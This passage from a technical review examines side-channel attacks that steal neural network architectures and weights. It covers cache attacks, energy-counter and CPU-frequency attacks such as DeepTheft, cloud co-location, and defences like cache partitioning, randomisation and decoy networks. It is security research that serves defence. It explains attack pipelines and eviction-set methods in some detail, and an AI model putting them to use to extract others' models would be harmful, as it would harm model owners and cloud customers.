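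Cache and power attacks differ in how closely they let an attacker copy the victim network. Joud and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which is how well the copy does its task, from fidelity, which is how closely its answers match the original's, including the wrong ones. A power attacker who recovers the weights gets fidelity almost automatically. A cache attacker recovers only the architecture and must train the copy. Training on their own data could produce an accurate network, but reproducing the victim's mistakes would require training on the victim's answers.

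Developers often round a network's weights to fit it onto a small device. An attacker who recovers the weights perfectly from that device gets the rounded values, which may differ from the developers' original ones.

### Why the methods don't transfer

A cache trace shows which memory addresses the victim used, while a power trace also varies with the values being processed. This extra information favors power analysis, but each method also depends on the hardware it was designed for.

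A cache attack needs a cache and a second program, run by the attacker on the same chip as the network. A simple microcontroller has neither. The ATmega328P reads its data memory in a fixed number of cycles, so there are no timing differences to measure, and it normally runs only the program the manufacturer installed. The Cortex-M7 chip that Coqueret and colleagues attacked has small caches, but the attacker would still need a way to run their own code on it, and anyone who could install code on such a device could often copy the weights directly.

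A server runs programs for many customers at once, so a cache attacker can run code on the same machine as the victim. A power attacker needs physical access, which is hard to get because the server is in a locked building. Even an employee with a probe would have trouble recovering weights, because several cores work at the same time and each can multiply many pairs of numbers with a single instruction.

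A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose N multiplications happen at once, and each adds an equal and independent amount of variation to the signal. The correlation between the signal and a correct prediction for one of them is then at most

r = 1 / √N

The number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly as 1 / r<sup>2</sup>, and therefore in proportion to N. With eight cores that each multiply eight pairs of numbers at once, N is 64, so the correlation can't exceed 0.125 and the attacker needs about 64 times as many traces as on a chip that does one multiplication at a time. An attacker would do worse in practice, because the processor also reorders instructions, so the same multiplication doesn't always happen at the same point in the trace.

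Power attacks are also harder on modern chips because the part of the power signal that depends on the data is a smaller share of the total. Sanjaya and colleagues explain that smaller transistors leak more current even when they aren't switching. In many chips, this leakage now uses about as much power as switching does.

### How DeepTheft works

Gao and colleagues read two of RAPL's values, the energy used by all the cores together and the energy used by main memory. RAPL's software interface limited them to 1,000 readings a second. At 3 GHz, that is one reading every three million clock cycles, while Yan and colleagues checked the cache every 2,000 cycles.

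The attacker therefore can't pick out individual operations, and relies on machine learning to recognise whole layers:

1. Record the energy use of thousands of known networks on the same type of processor. PyTorch's profiling tool shows when each layer starts and ends, so the attacker can label every reading with a type of layer.
2. Train a network to predict these labels. It combines a U-Net, a design that researchers often use to divide images into regions, with a component that tracks the order of events.
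3. Send the victim a batch of images, record the trace, and use the trained network to divide it into layers.
4. Estimate the sizes of each layer from its part of the trace, using seven more trained networks.

Short layers are a problem in the second step. One convolution can take up more than half the readings, while a fully connected layer may have only one or two, so a network could label most readings correctly and still miss the short layers. Gao and colleagues added a second term to the training objective:

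loss = −Σ<sub>m</sub> log p<sub>m</sub>

Here p<sub>m</sub> is the average probability the network assigns to the correct type across the readings in layer m. Each layer adds one value to the sum however long it lasts, so the network must also learn to classify the short ones. In an experiment with 500 training architectures, removing this term reduced the accuracy of the recovered sequences from 96.2% to 83.6%.

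For most sizes, the trained networks choose from a short list. Filters, for example, can be 1, 3, 5 or 7 wide. The number of filters could be almost anything, so the attacker calculates it from the amount of work in the layer:

work = C<sub>in</sub> × K<sup>2</sup> × C<sub>out</sub> × H × W × B

C<sub>in</sub> is the number of input channels, K is the filter width, C<sub>out</sub> is the number of filters, H and W are the height and width of the output, and B is the number of images in the batch. The attacker knows C<sub>in</sub> from the previous layer, has already estimated K and the stride, and knows the image size and B because they sent the batch. If they can estimate the work from the energy trace, only C<sub>out</sub> is unknown.

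Take a layer with 64 input channels, 3-by-3 filters and a 56-by-56 output, and a batch of 128 images. If the estimate of the work is 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> multiplications, then

C<sub>out</sub> = 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> / (64 × 9 × 56 × 56 × 128) ≈ 60.6

The attacker rounds this to the nearest power of two on a logarithmic scale, which is 64. Any estimate between about 45 and 90 rounds to 64, so it could be up to 29% too low or 41% too high without changing the answer.

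### How well it worked

Gao and colleagues generated 11,152 architectures, trained on 10,000 of them and tested on the rest. The deepest was ResNet152. The recovered sequences of layers were 99.75% correct, or about one missing, extra or wrong layer in 400. For the sizes, the average F1 score, which accounts for both wrong and missed answers, was 99.6%. Most of the cache attacks were tested on only two to thirteen networks.

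The test networks resembled the training ones, though, since both sets consisted of variations on VGG and ResNet and random combinations of the same kinds of layer. The rounding rule also assumes that designers always choose powers of two, so the attacker would record AlexNet's 384-filter layers as having 512 filters. The method leaves out depthwise convolutions, which are common in networks for phones and CPUs, so it couldn't have reconstructed ProxylessNAS-CPU.

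Gao and colleagues say that a single query is enough, but each of their queries was a batch of 64 to 256 images. The average layer segment lasted about 1,024 readings, or one second. A segment might last only 4 to 16 milliseconds with a single image, and many short layers would fall between two readings. The attack may therefore not work on a service that processes one image at a time, and they don't report testing batches smaller than 64.

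RAPL also adds up the energy of all the cores, so any other program on the processor affects the trace. With a web server running in another container, the accuracy of the layer sequences fell from 98.1% to 94.8%, but it isn't clear whether the server was handling any requests. Repeating each measurement three times raised accuracy to 96.9%. When the researchers overloaded the processor, it dropped to 46.7%.

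The trained networks don't transfer well to a different processor either. Accuracy was only 59.8% on an Intel i7-4710MQ, but it rose to 97.6% after further training on 100 architectures run on that processor. An attacker who has already done the long preparation can therefore adapt it to a new processor with fairly little extra work.

### Who can read the energy counter

Linux used to let any user read RAPL. After researchers disclosed the PLATYPUS attack in 2020, Linux restricted access to administrators, and ordinary users now get only zeros. Docker runs programs in containers, which separate them from other programs on the same machine while sharing the operating system. Gao and colleagues found that a program in a Docker container could still read the real values, probably because programs in these containers run as administrator by default. They reported the problem in July 2023, and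 Docker's security team asked them to keep it secret until 19 September, before the release of a fix.

Some virtual machines on Amazon's cloud also gave customers access to energy readings. The researchers list six types that did, all of the large "8xlarge" size, and six smaller types that did not. On one of the large machines, they recorded the memory's energy use while a network ran, and the trace looked like the one from their own computer. They conclude that one customer could steal another's network architecture this way, but they don't report attempting it.

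DeepTheft therefore needs a permission that cache attackers don't, and Liu and colleagues point out that disabling RAPL would stop it. But Gao and colleagues repeated the attack using the processor's clock frequency, which ordinary users could read on the Ubuntu system they tested. Processors adjust their frequency partly to stay within power limits, so the frequency carries some of the same information as RAPL. The layer sequences recovered this way were 99.04% correct, almost as good as with RAPL. Preventing this version would require turning off the features that vary the frequency, which would presumably slow the processor or waste energy.

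### Could RAPL reveal weights?

The low reading rate explains why Gao and colleagues recovered no weights. A core that does eight multiplications per cycle would do about 24 million between two readings. By the earlier formula, the correlation between a reading and any one multiplication would be at most 0.0002.

Main memory's energy use alone was also enough to recover 97.8% of the layer sequence. That energy mainly reflects how much data the processor moves, which is closer to what a cache attacker observes than to the bit counts in CSI NN. DeepTheft uses a power channel but does not rely on the bit counts that make power so revealing on a microcontroller.

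Readings taken through software can still depend on the values being processed. The frequency method comes from Hertzbleed, an earlier attack that recovered secrets from cryptographic software because the processor's frequency varied with the data. Encryption programs can repeat the same calculation on the same key for a long time, which makes a tiny difference measurable. A neural network uses millions of weights in quick succession, so an attacker would need some way to make it repeat a small piece of work, perhaps by controlling the operating system, as in Park and colleagues' attack on SGX enclaves.

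### Small boards with caches

Gao and colleagues cite an attack in which Xiang and colleagues inferred neural network architectures from the power use of a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that has a multi-core ARM processor with caches and usually runs Linux. Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier on the power traces, so the attacker chooses among known designs. Joud and colleagues list this as an attack on a microcontroller, but an important difference is that the owner of a Raspberry Pi can install other people's programs on it.

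One of those programs could attempt a cache attack. Xu and colleagues have already used Prime+Probe on another ARM processor, Apple's M1, though not to recover neural network architectures. The same board could therefore be attacked by someone who steals it and attaches a probe, or through the cache by someone who persuades its owner to install an app.

The Jetson Nano is a similar board with a 128-core GPU. Chmielewski and Weissbart ran PyTorch on it under Linux and attacked it with an electromagnetic probe. The traces were noisy and misaligned, so they relied only on patterns they could see, and left recovering the weights and the sizes in convolutional layers to future work. They had physical access to the device, as Batina and colleagues did, but learned much less because the computation was much harder to separate into single operations. A cache attacker on the same board would miss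 the matrix multiplications, which run on the GPU, but might still see the framework's calls on the CPU.

### Channel or access

These attacks are better grouped by the access the attacker has than by channel. Grouping by channel would put DeepTheft with CSI NN, although the two differ in hardware, equipment and result. DeepTheft has more in common with the cache attacks, in which the attacker also runs a program on a shared x86 processor and learns the architecture but not the weights. The survey by Sanjaya and colleagues allows for this by separately classifying power attacks by how the attacker takes the measurements, which puts reading RAPL and attaching a probe in different groups.

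An attacker's access is a less reliable guide to what they can recover, as the Jetson Nano shows. DeepSteal, a 2022 attack that Liu and colleagues describe, is an exception in the other direction because it recovers information about weights without a probe. It uses Rowhammer, a fault in some memory chips that lets a program disturb neighbouring memory by repeatedly accessing the same rows, and infers stored bits from the effects. The attacker must already know the architecture, which a cache attack or DeepTheft could supply. Gao and colleagues suggest combining their attack with DeepSteal, but they don't report trying it.

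## How practical are the cache attacks, and what stops them?

Researchers have mostly run cache attacks against neural networks on their own quiet machines. The best evidence that such attacks could work elsewhere comes from cryptography. In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used Prime+Probe to recover secret numbers from another program on Google's cloud. Their techniques would probably work against neural networks running on CPUs, but they didn't test this. Several defences can stop the attacks, but most of them slow programs down or cost money.

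### What the laboratory left out

For Cache Telepathy, Yan and colleagues ran the attacker and the single-threaded victim on the same operating system, each fixed to its own core, with no virtual machines. In their 2020 attack, Hong and colleagues used a virtual machine to imitate a cloud, but ran it on their own computer.

A real service would probably use several threads, which would make calls to the matrix routine harder to count. DeepRecon should be less affected, because the framework usually starts one layer at a time, however many threads compute that layer. Both attacks would be harder to carry out on a service that handles several requests at once, since the traces of different inferences would mix. The attacker would have to wait until the service was handling only one request.

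### Getting onto the same machine

A cloud attacker first has to run a program on the same computer as the victim, which is called co-location, but the cloud's scheduling software controls where each program runs. A 2015 study found that attackers could do this on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017). Hong and colleagues relied on research from that period when they wrote that co-location needs no sophisticated techniques.

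Getting onto the same machine as a victim has since become harder. In *Everywhere All at Once*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) say this is because data centres have grown and most customers now use virtual private clouds, which separate their networks from one another. The researchers still managed it on Cloud Run, a Google service that runs customers' code in short-lived containers. They report that when a victim had containers on several machines, their methods could reach a large portion of them.

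*Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general method for serverless clouds, where customers upload functions and the provider chooses the machines. The attacker uses the normal customer interface to learn how the scheduler behaves, then exploits that behavior. For example, some schedulers choose a machine based partly on which software packages it already has. An attacker who requested the same machine-learning framework as the victim might therefore be more likely to be placed on the same machine.

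Co-location therefore seems achievable on serverless platforms, though it takes preparation and the attacker has to pay for the containers. This evidence is less relevant to large models, which providers often run on dedicated machines.

### Noise from other customers

Amazon's security documentation rules out Prime+Probe on the last-level cache as impractical. *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud companies still doubt whether attackers can achieve co-location and overcome the noise.

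On Cloud Run, other programs used each set of the last-level cache an average of 11.5 times per millisecond, compared with 0.29 times on a quiet local machine. This noise was about the same between 3 and 5 in the morning, so waiting for a quiet hour didn't help. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the provider may shut down machines when demand falls, which keeps the remaining ones busy.

The noise first interferes with finding an eviction set, a group of the attacker's own addresses that fills one cache set. The attacker loads some candidate addresses and checks whether they have pushed out a chosen line. If another customer's program pushes it out first, the attacker draws the wrong conclusion. The researchers tried two existing methods, each in an ordinary and an optimised version:

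| Method | Success on a quiet machine | Success on Cloud Run | Average time, quiet machine | Average time, Cloud Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group testing | 97.0% | 39.4% | 33 ms | 714 ms |
| Group testing, optimised | 98.8% | 56.0% | 21 ms | 512 ms |
| Prime+Scope | 98.5% | 3.2% | 56 ms | 580 ms |
| Prime+Scope, optimised | 98.2% | 6.9% | 55 ms | 572 ms |

An attacker needs many eviction sets, because an ordinary program knows only the last 12 bits of a physical address. On the server processors that Cloud Run mostly used, this leaves 32 possible cache sets in each of 28 sections of the last-level cache:

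32 × 28 = 896

If the attacker also doesn't know where in its memory page the victim's line sits, there are 64 times as many possibilities, or 57,344. At the optimised group-testing rate, covering them all would take

57,344 × 0.512 seconds / 0.56 ≈ 52,400 seconds

or 14.6 hours. Cloud Run ends a request after an hour at most, and some other platforms allow only 10 to 15 minutes.

Zhao and colleagues reduced this to 2.4 minutes with two changes. First, the attacker discards about 15 in every 16 candidates in advance, because two addresses that belong to different sets in the level-2 cache can't belong to the same set in the last level. Second, the attacker does a binary search for the smallest number of candidates that pushes out the chosen line. The last address in that group must belong to the same set as the line, and the attacker repeats the search until they have enough such addresses.

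### Newer cache designs

Park and colleagues object to GANRED because the last-level cache in Intel's server processors no longer copies the private caches, which is true from the Skylake generation on. But this design doesn't stop Prime+Probe in general. The processor still has to track which core holds each line, and it does so in a shared directory called the snoop filter. When an entry leaves this directory, the processor also removes the line from the core's private cache. Zhao and colleagues therefore filled sets of the snoop filter instead of the last-level cache. A similar change might make GANRED work on these processors.

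### Would the cloud attack work on a neural network?

The target on Cloud Run was an old version of OpenSSL, an encryption library, with a known weakness. It creates a secret 571-bit number for each signature and runs different code depending on whether each bit is a one or a zero. Zhao and colleagues found a signal in 47 of 52 tests with the attacker and victim on the same machine. In those 47, they recovered a median of 81% of the bits, and about 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. The attack took an average of 19 seconds once the attacker and victim shared a machine. The researchers ran all the victims themselves.

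A neural network should be an easier target in some ways. Its architecture stays the same from one inference to the next, so the attacker can combine recordings of many inferences, whereas the secret number changes with every signature. The matrix routine is also slower. Calls to oncopy in Cache Telepathy's published trace came about 900,000 cycles apart, while the encryption code used the monitored line as often as every 4,850 cycles.

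At 2 GHz, 900,000 cycles last 0.45 milliseconds. With Cloud Run's noise, other programs would use the same cache set about five times in that interval:

0.45 × 11.5 ≈ 5.2

The attacker would take about 450 readings in the same time, so the filters Yan and colleagues used might still remove most of the noise. The newer method also loads the attacker's addresses 12 times in a row, so attempts to evict the victim's line should fail less often.

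However, the attacker would have to monitor two functions, whereas Zhao and colleagues monitored one cache set at a time. A large network also fills much of the cache with its own data, which would add false readings. The attack therefore looks plausible for a single-threaded network on a CPU and much less certain for a busy service.

### Networks that run on a GPU

In 2020, Yan and colleagues wrote that inference generally runs on CPUs because they respond quickly, and gave Facebook and Amazon as examples. That claim is out of date for large language models, which mostly run on GPUs or other accelerators. CPUs still run many smaller networks, but their share of inference is hard to measure, partly because many of these networks are built into ordinary applications.

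Cache Telepathy doesn't work on a network whose multiplications run on a GPU, but Hong and colleagues expected DeepRecon to keep working. In 2020, they made the same claim for their second attack, explaining that the framework calls the same C++ function either way, and that this function decides whether to use the GPU. They don't report testing either attack with a GPU.

The claim is plausible for the order of the layers, since the CPU normally has to start each operation on the GPU. But at least some of the functions on the 2020 list seem to be specific to CPUs, so an attacker would have to find substitutes for them. PyTorch's relu6 function, for instance, is in a file called LegacyTHFunctionsCPU.

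Layer sizes are harder to recover. Hong and colleagues say computation time is proportional to operand size on a GPU too, so the attacker would only need to make new measurements. But PyTorch usually hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result, so the time between two calls on the CPU may show how long it took to start an operation, not how long the GPU took to finish it. The attacker would also lose the matrix multiplication counts that identified ProxylessNAS-CPU, because they came from a CPU library.

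Some serving software goes further by recording a sequence of GPU operations once and then replaying it. The CPU may then call very few of the framework's functions during an inference.

### No shared memory and no shared cores

Zhao and colleagues consider Flush+Reload no longer feasible in modern clouds because cloud companies don't merge memory pages between customers. This is a serious problem for Hong and colleagues' cloud scenario, where the attacker uses Flush+Reload from a separate virtual machine. Their attack remains realistic between programs on the same personal computer, which normally share libraries.

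The cost is extra memory, because the machine has to store identical pages several times. Cloud companies have evidently accepted this.

On a personal computer, a developer could build the framework into the program instead of using a shared library. This helps only if the attacker can't read the program file, because a program that opens the file shares the same memory pages. Zhao and colleagues used this sharing in some of their tests to check that they had found the right cache set.

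Neither change stops Prime+Probe. The encryption code attacked on Cloud Run was part of the victim's own program, and Cache Telepathy left the same number of candidate architectures on OpenBLAS with Prime+Probe as with Flush+Reload.

Cloud companies also generally prevent two customers from using the same core at the same time. This blocks attacks that need a shared core, including DeepCache's level-1 version and the attack in *Detokenization Leaks*, but not attacks on the last-level cache.

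### Dedicated hosts

Renting a whole machine prevents cache attacks by other customers, because they can no longer run code on the same hardware. The Register cites this risk as a reason many customers are willing to pay for dedicated machines. They pay for the whole machine even when their network uses only part of it.

A dedicated machine doesn't protect against software the customer installs. The malicious browser extension in Hong and colleagues' anti-virus example would already be running on the victim's computer.

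### Dividing the cache

Partitioning gives each program its own part of the cache, so the attacker can't push out the victim's lines. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) does this by reserving some places in every set for each program. Yan and colleagues say it would block their attack, but they didn't test it or measure the slowdown.

The processors on Cloud Run have 11 places in each set of the last-level cache, so CAT could create at most 11 completely separate parts. Each would hold 3.5 MB of a 38.5 MB cache. A machine might have more than 11 customers, and a program with a large working set would have to fetch data from main memory more often.

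CAT also needs to be combined with a ban on shared pages. It restricts where a program can place new lines, but the program can still get hits on lines in another program's part of the cache, and Flush+Reload needs only those hits. CAT may also leave the snoop filter undivided, in which case the method from the Cloud Run attack could still work.

An operating system can divide the cache without special hardware by page colouring, which gives each program memory that maps to different cache sets. Hong and colleagues say that such hardware and operating-system defences remain optional or rare because they slow programs down. Zhao and colleagues describe partitioning as slow and often complex to build.

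### Randomising the cache

A randomised cache makes it harder to find eviction sets. CEASER, a 2018 design, encrypts each address before using it to choose a cache set, and changes the mapping periodically. The attacker has to find a new eviction set after every change. Flush+Reload would still work because the attacker reloads the victim's own line and doesn't need to know which set it is in.

Yan and colleagues expect that CEASER and similar randomised caches would stop their attack with a moderate slowdown if manufacturers adopted them. Zhao and colleagues say these caches perform well but don't provide comprehensive security. Other researchers have devised ways to find eviction sets in them.

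One such method, Prime+Prune+Probe, almost always fails when even one memory-intensive program runs in the background. That program caused only about a tenth as much cache activity as there is on Cloud Run. Randomisation might therefore protect a busy cloud server better than tests on quiet machines suggest, at least until someone develops a method that tolerates more noise.

### Changing the matrix multiplication

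A library that stopped cutting matrices into blocks would defeat Cache Telepathy but be very slow. Yan and colleagues also considered removing only the special treatment of the first block of A, in which the library packs B in small pieces. They concluded that this would make some dimensions slightly harder to recover but wouldn't stop the attack.

They also suggest making the matrices small enough that the attacker gets only ranges for m and k. Their example is quantisation, which stores each number in fewer bits but leaves the number of rows and columns unchanged. It is more likely to help indirectly, by fitting more numbers in the cache so that the library can use larger blocks.

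Even then, the protection would be limited, because the attacker can often narrow a range to one value, as with ResNet-50 on OpenBLAS.

Hong and colleagues propose adding random rows and columns of zeros to the matrices and removing the extra results afterwards. They report no measurements, but the cost is easy to estimate. Enlarging m, k and n by 10% each increases the number of multiplications by a third:

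1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33

An attacker who observes several queries could cancel out random changes to a layer's apparent size. Padding the layer to the same larger size every time would avoid this weakness, because every query would then show the same false size.

### Decoys and extra layers

Hong and colleagues' DeepRecon paper tests two defences that need no change to the hardware or operating system. The first runs a very small decoy network, called a TinyNet, alongside the victim. The attacker can see that a function was called but not which program called it, so the decoy's calls mix with the victim's.

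The second defence disguises the network itself. It adds layers whose output has the same dimensions as their input, and splits paths with shortcuts into several paths without them, from which the program chooses at random. The researchers applied it to the first three of ResNet50's 16 blocks. ResNet50 really has 53 convolutions, 49 relus and 16 merges:

| Defence | Convolutions counted | Relus counted | Merges counted | Total errors | Seconds per inference | Increase in time |
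|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 48.9 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 17.9 | – |
| Decoy with one convolution | 368.8 | 47.1 | 687.8 | 1,282 | 23.8 | 33% |
| Decoy with one convolution and one relu | 360.0 | 394.0 | 676.0 | 1,612 | 23.9 | 33% |
| Decoy with two convolutions, two relus and a merge | 414.6 | 715.1 | 782.3 | 2,211 | 26.3 | 47% |
| Three disguised blocks | 64.8 | 57.0 | 20.3 | 29 | 24.0 | 34% |

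Hong and colleagues describe these increases as small, saying that a decoy adds "only" 5.91 to 8.38 seconds. An increase of a third or more is expensive for a service that pays for its computing time. The 17.9-second baseline is also strange, because ResNet50 normally takes well under a second on a laptop CPU. It may include loading the framework and the network, so the percentages might be quite different for a service that keeps its network loaded.

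Disguising the whole network would add about 33 seconds and nearly triple the total time if each of the 16 blocks added as much as the first three did on average.

The decoys may also be less effective than the error totals suggest. With the simplest decoy, the attacker still counted 47.1 relus, close to the true 49, and the counts of pooling and fully connected layers stayed almost exact. Relus were the most informative attribute for recognising known networks, so the attacker might still identify ResNet50. The two larger decoys hide the relus, but an attacker who knew about the defence could record known networks with the same decoy running and train the decision trees on those counts. Hong and colleagues didn't test this.

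Two years later, Hong and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could recover the real sequence by observing several queries and looking for operations that repeat. Decoys probably have the same weakness against GANRED. Random decoy activity would make a correct candidate's trace match the victim's less well, but the attacker could average many recordings of the victim before comparing the traces. Decoy activity that varied with the victim's would be harder to remove.

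Hong and colleagues also discuss adding operations whose results the network ignores. They expect that a few of these would delay the attacker by only a few hours, while many would slow the network considerably. Another defense is to run independent operations in a different order each time, which takes extra memory for intermediate results. This could help a network with many parallel branches, but not a simple chain such as VGG, whose layers can run in only one order.

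### Do these defences help against power attacks?

Partitioning or randomising the cache and separating memory pages don't hide the victim's power use. DeepTheft reads the processor's energy counter. A dedicated host would stop another customer from doing this, but wouldn't stop someone from measuring power with a probe.

Decoys, padding and extra layers should help more, because they change the processor's work and therefore its energy use. But DeepTheft's accuracy fell seriously only when the processor was overloaded, so a decoy might need a lot of computation to hide the layers from the energy counter.

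On a microcontroller, shuffling the order of the multiplications inside each neuron would make weights harder to recover. If a neuron processes its 20 inputs in random order, a particular multiplication happens at a given moment in only one run out of 20. The correlation at that moment falls to about a twentieth, so the attacker needs about 400 times as many traces. An attacker who adds the signals from all 20 positions needs only about 20 times as many traces as without shuffling.

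Another defence, masking, combines each secret value with random numbers so that the chip never processes the value directly. Neither shuffling nor masking would give much protection against a cache attacker, because the program would still call the same functions for each layer.
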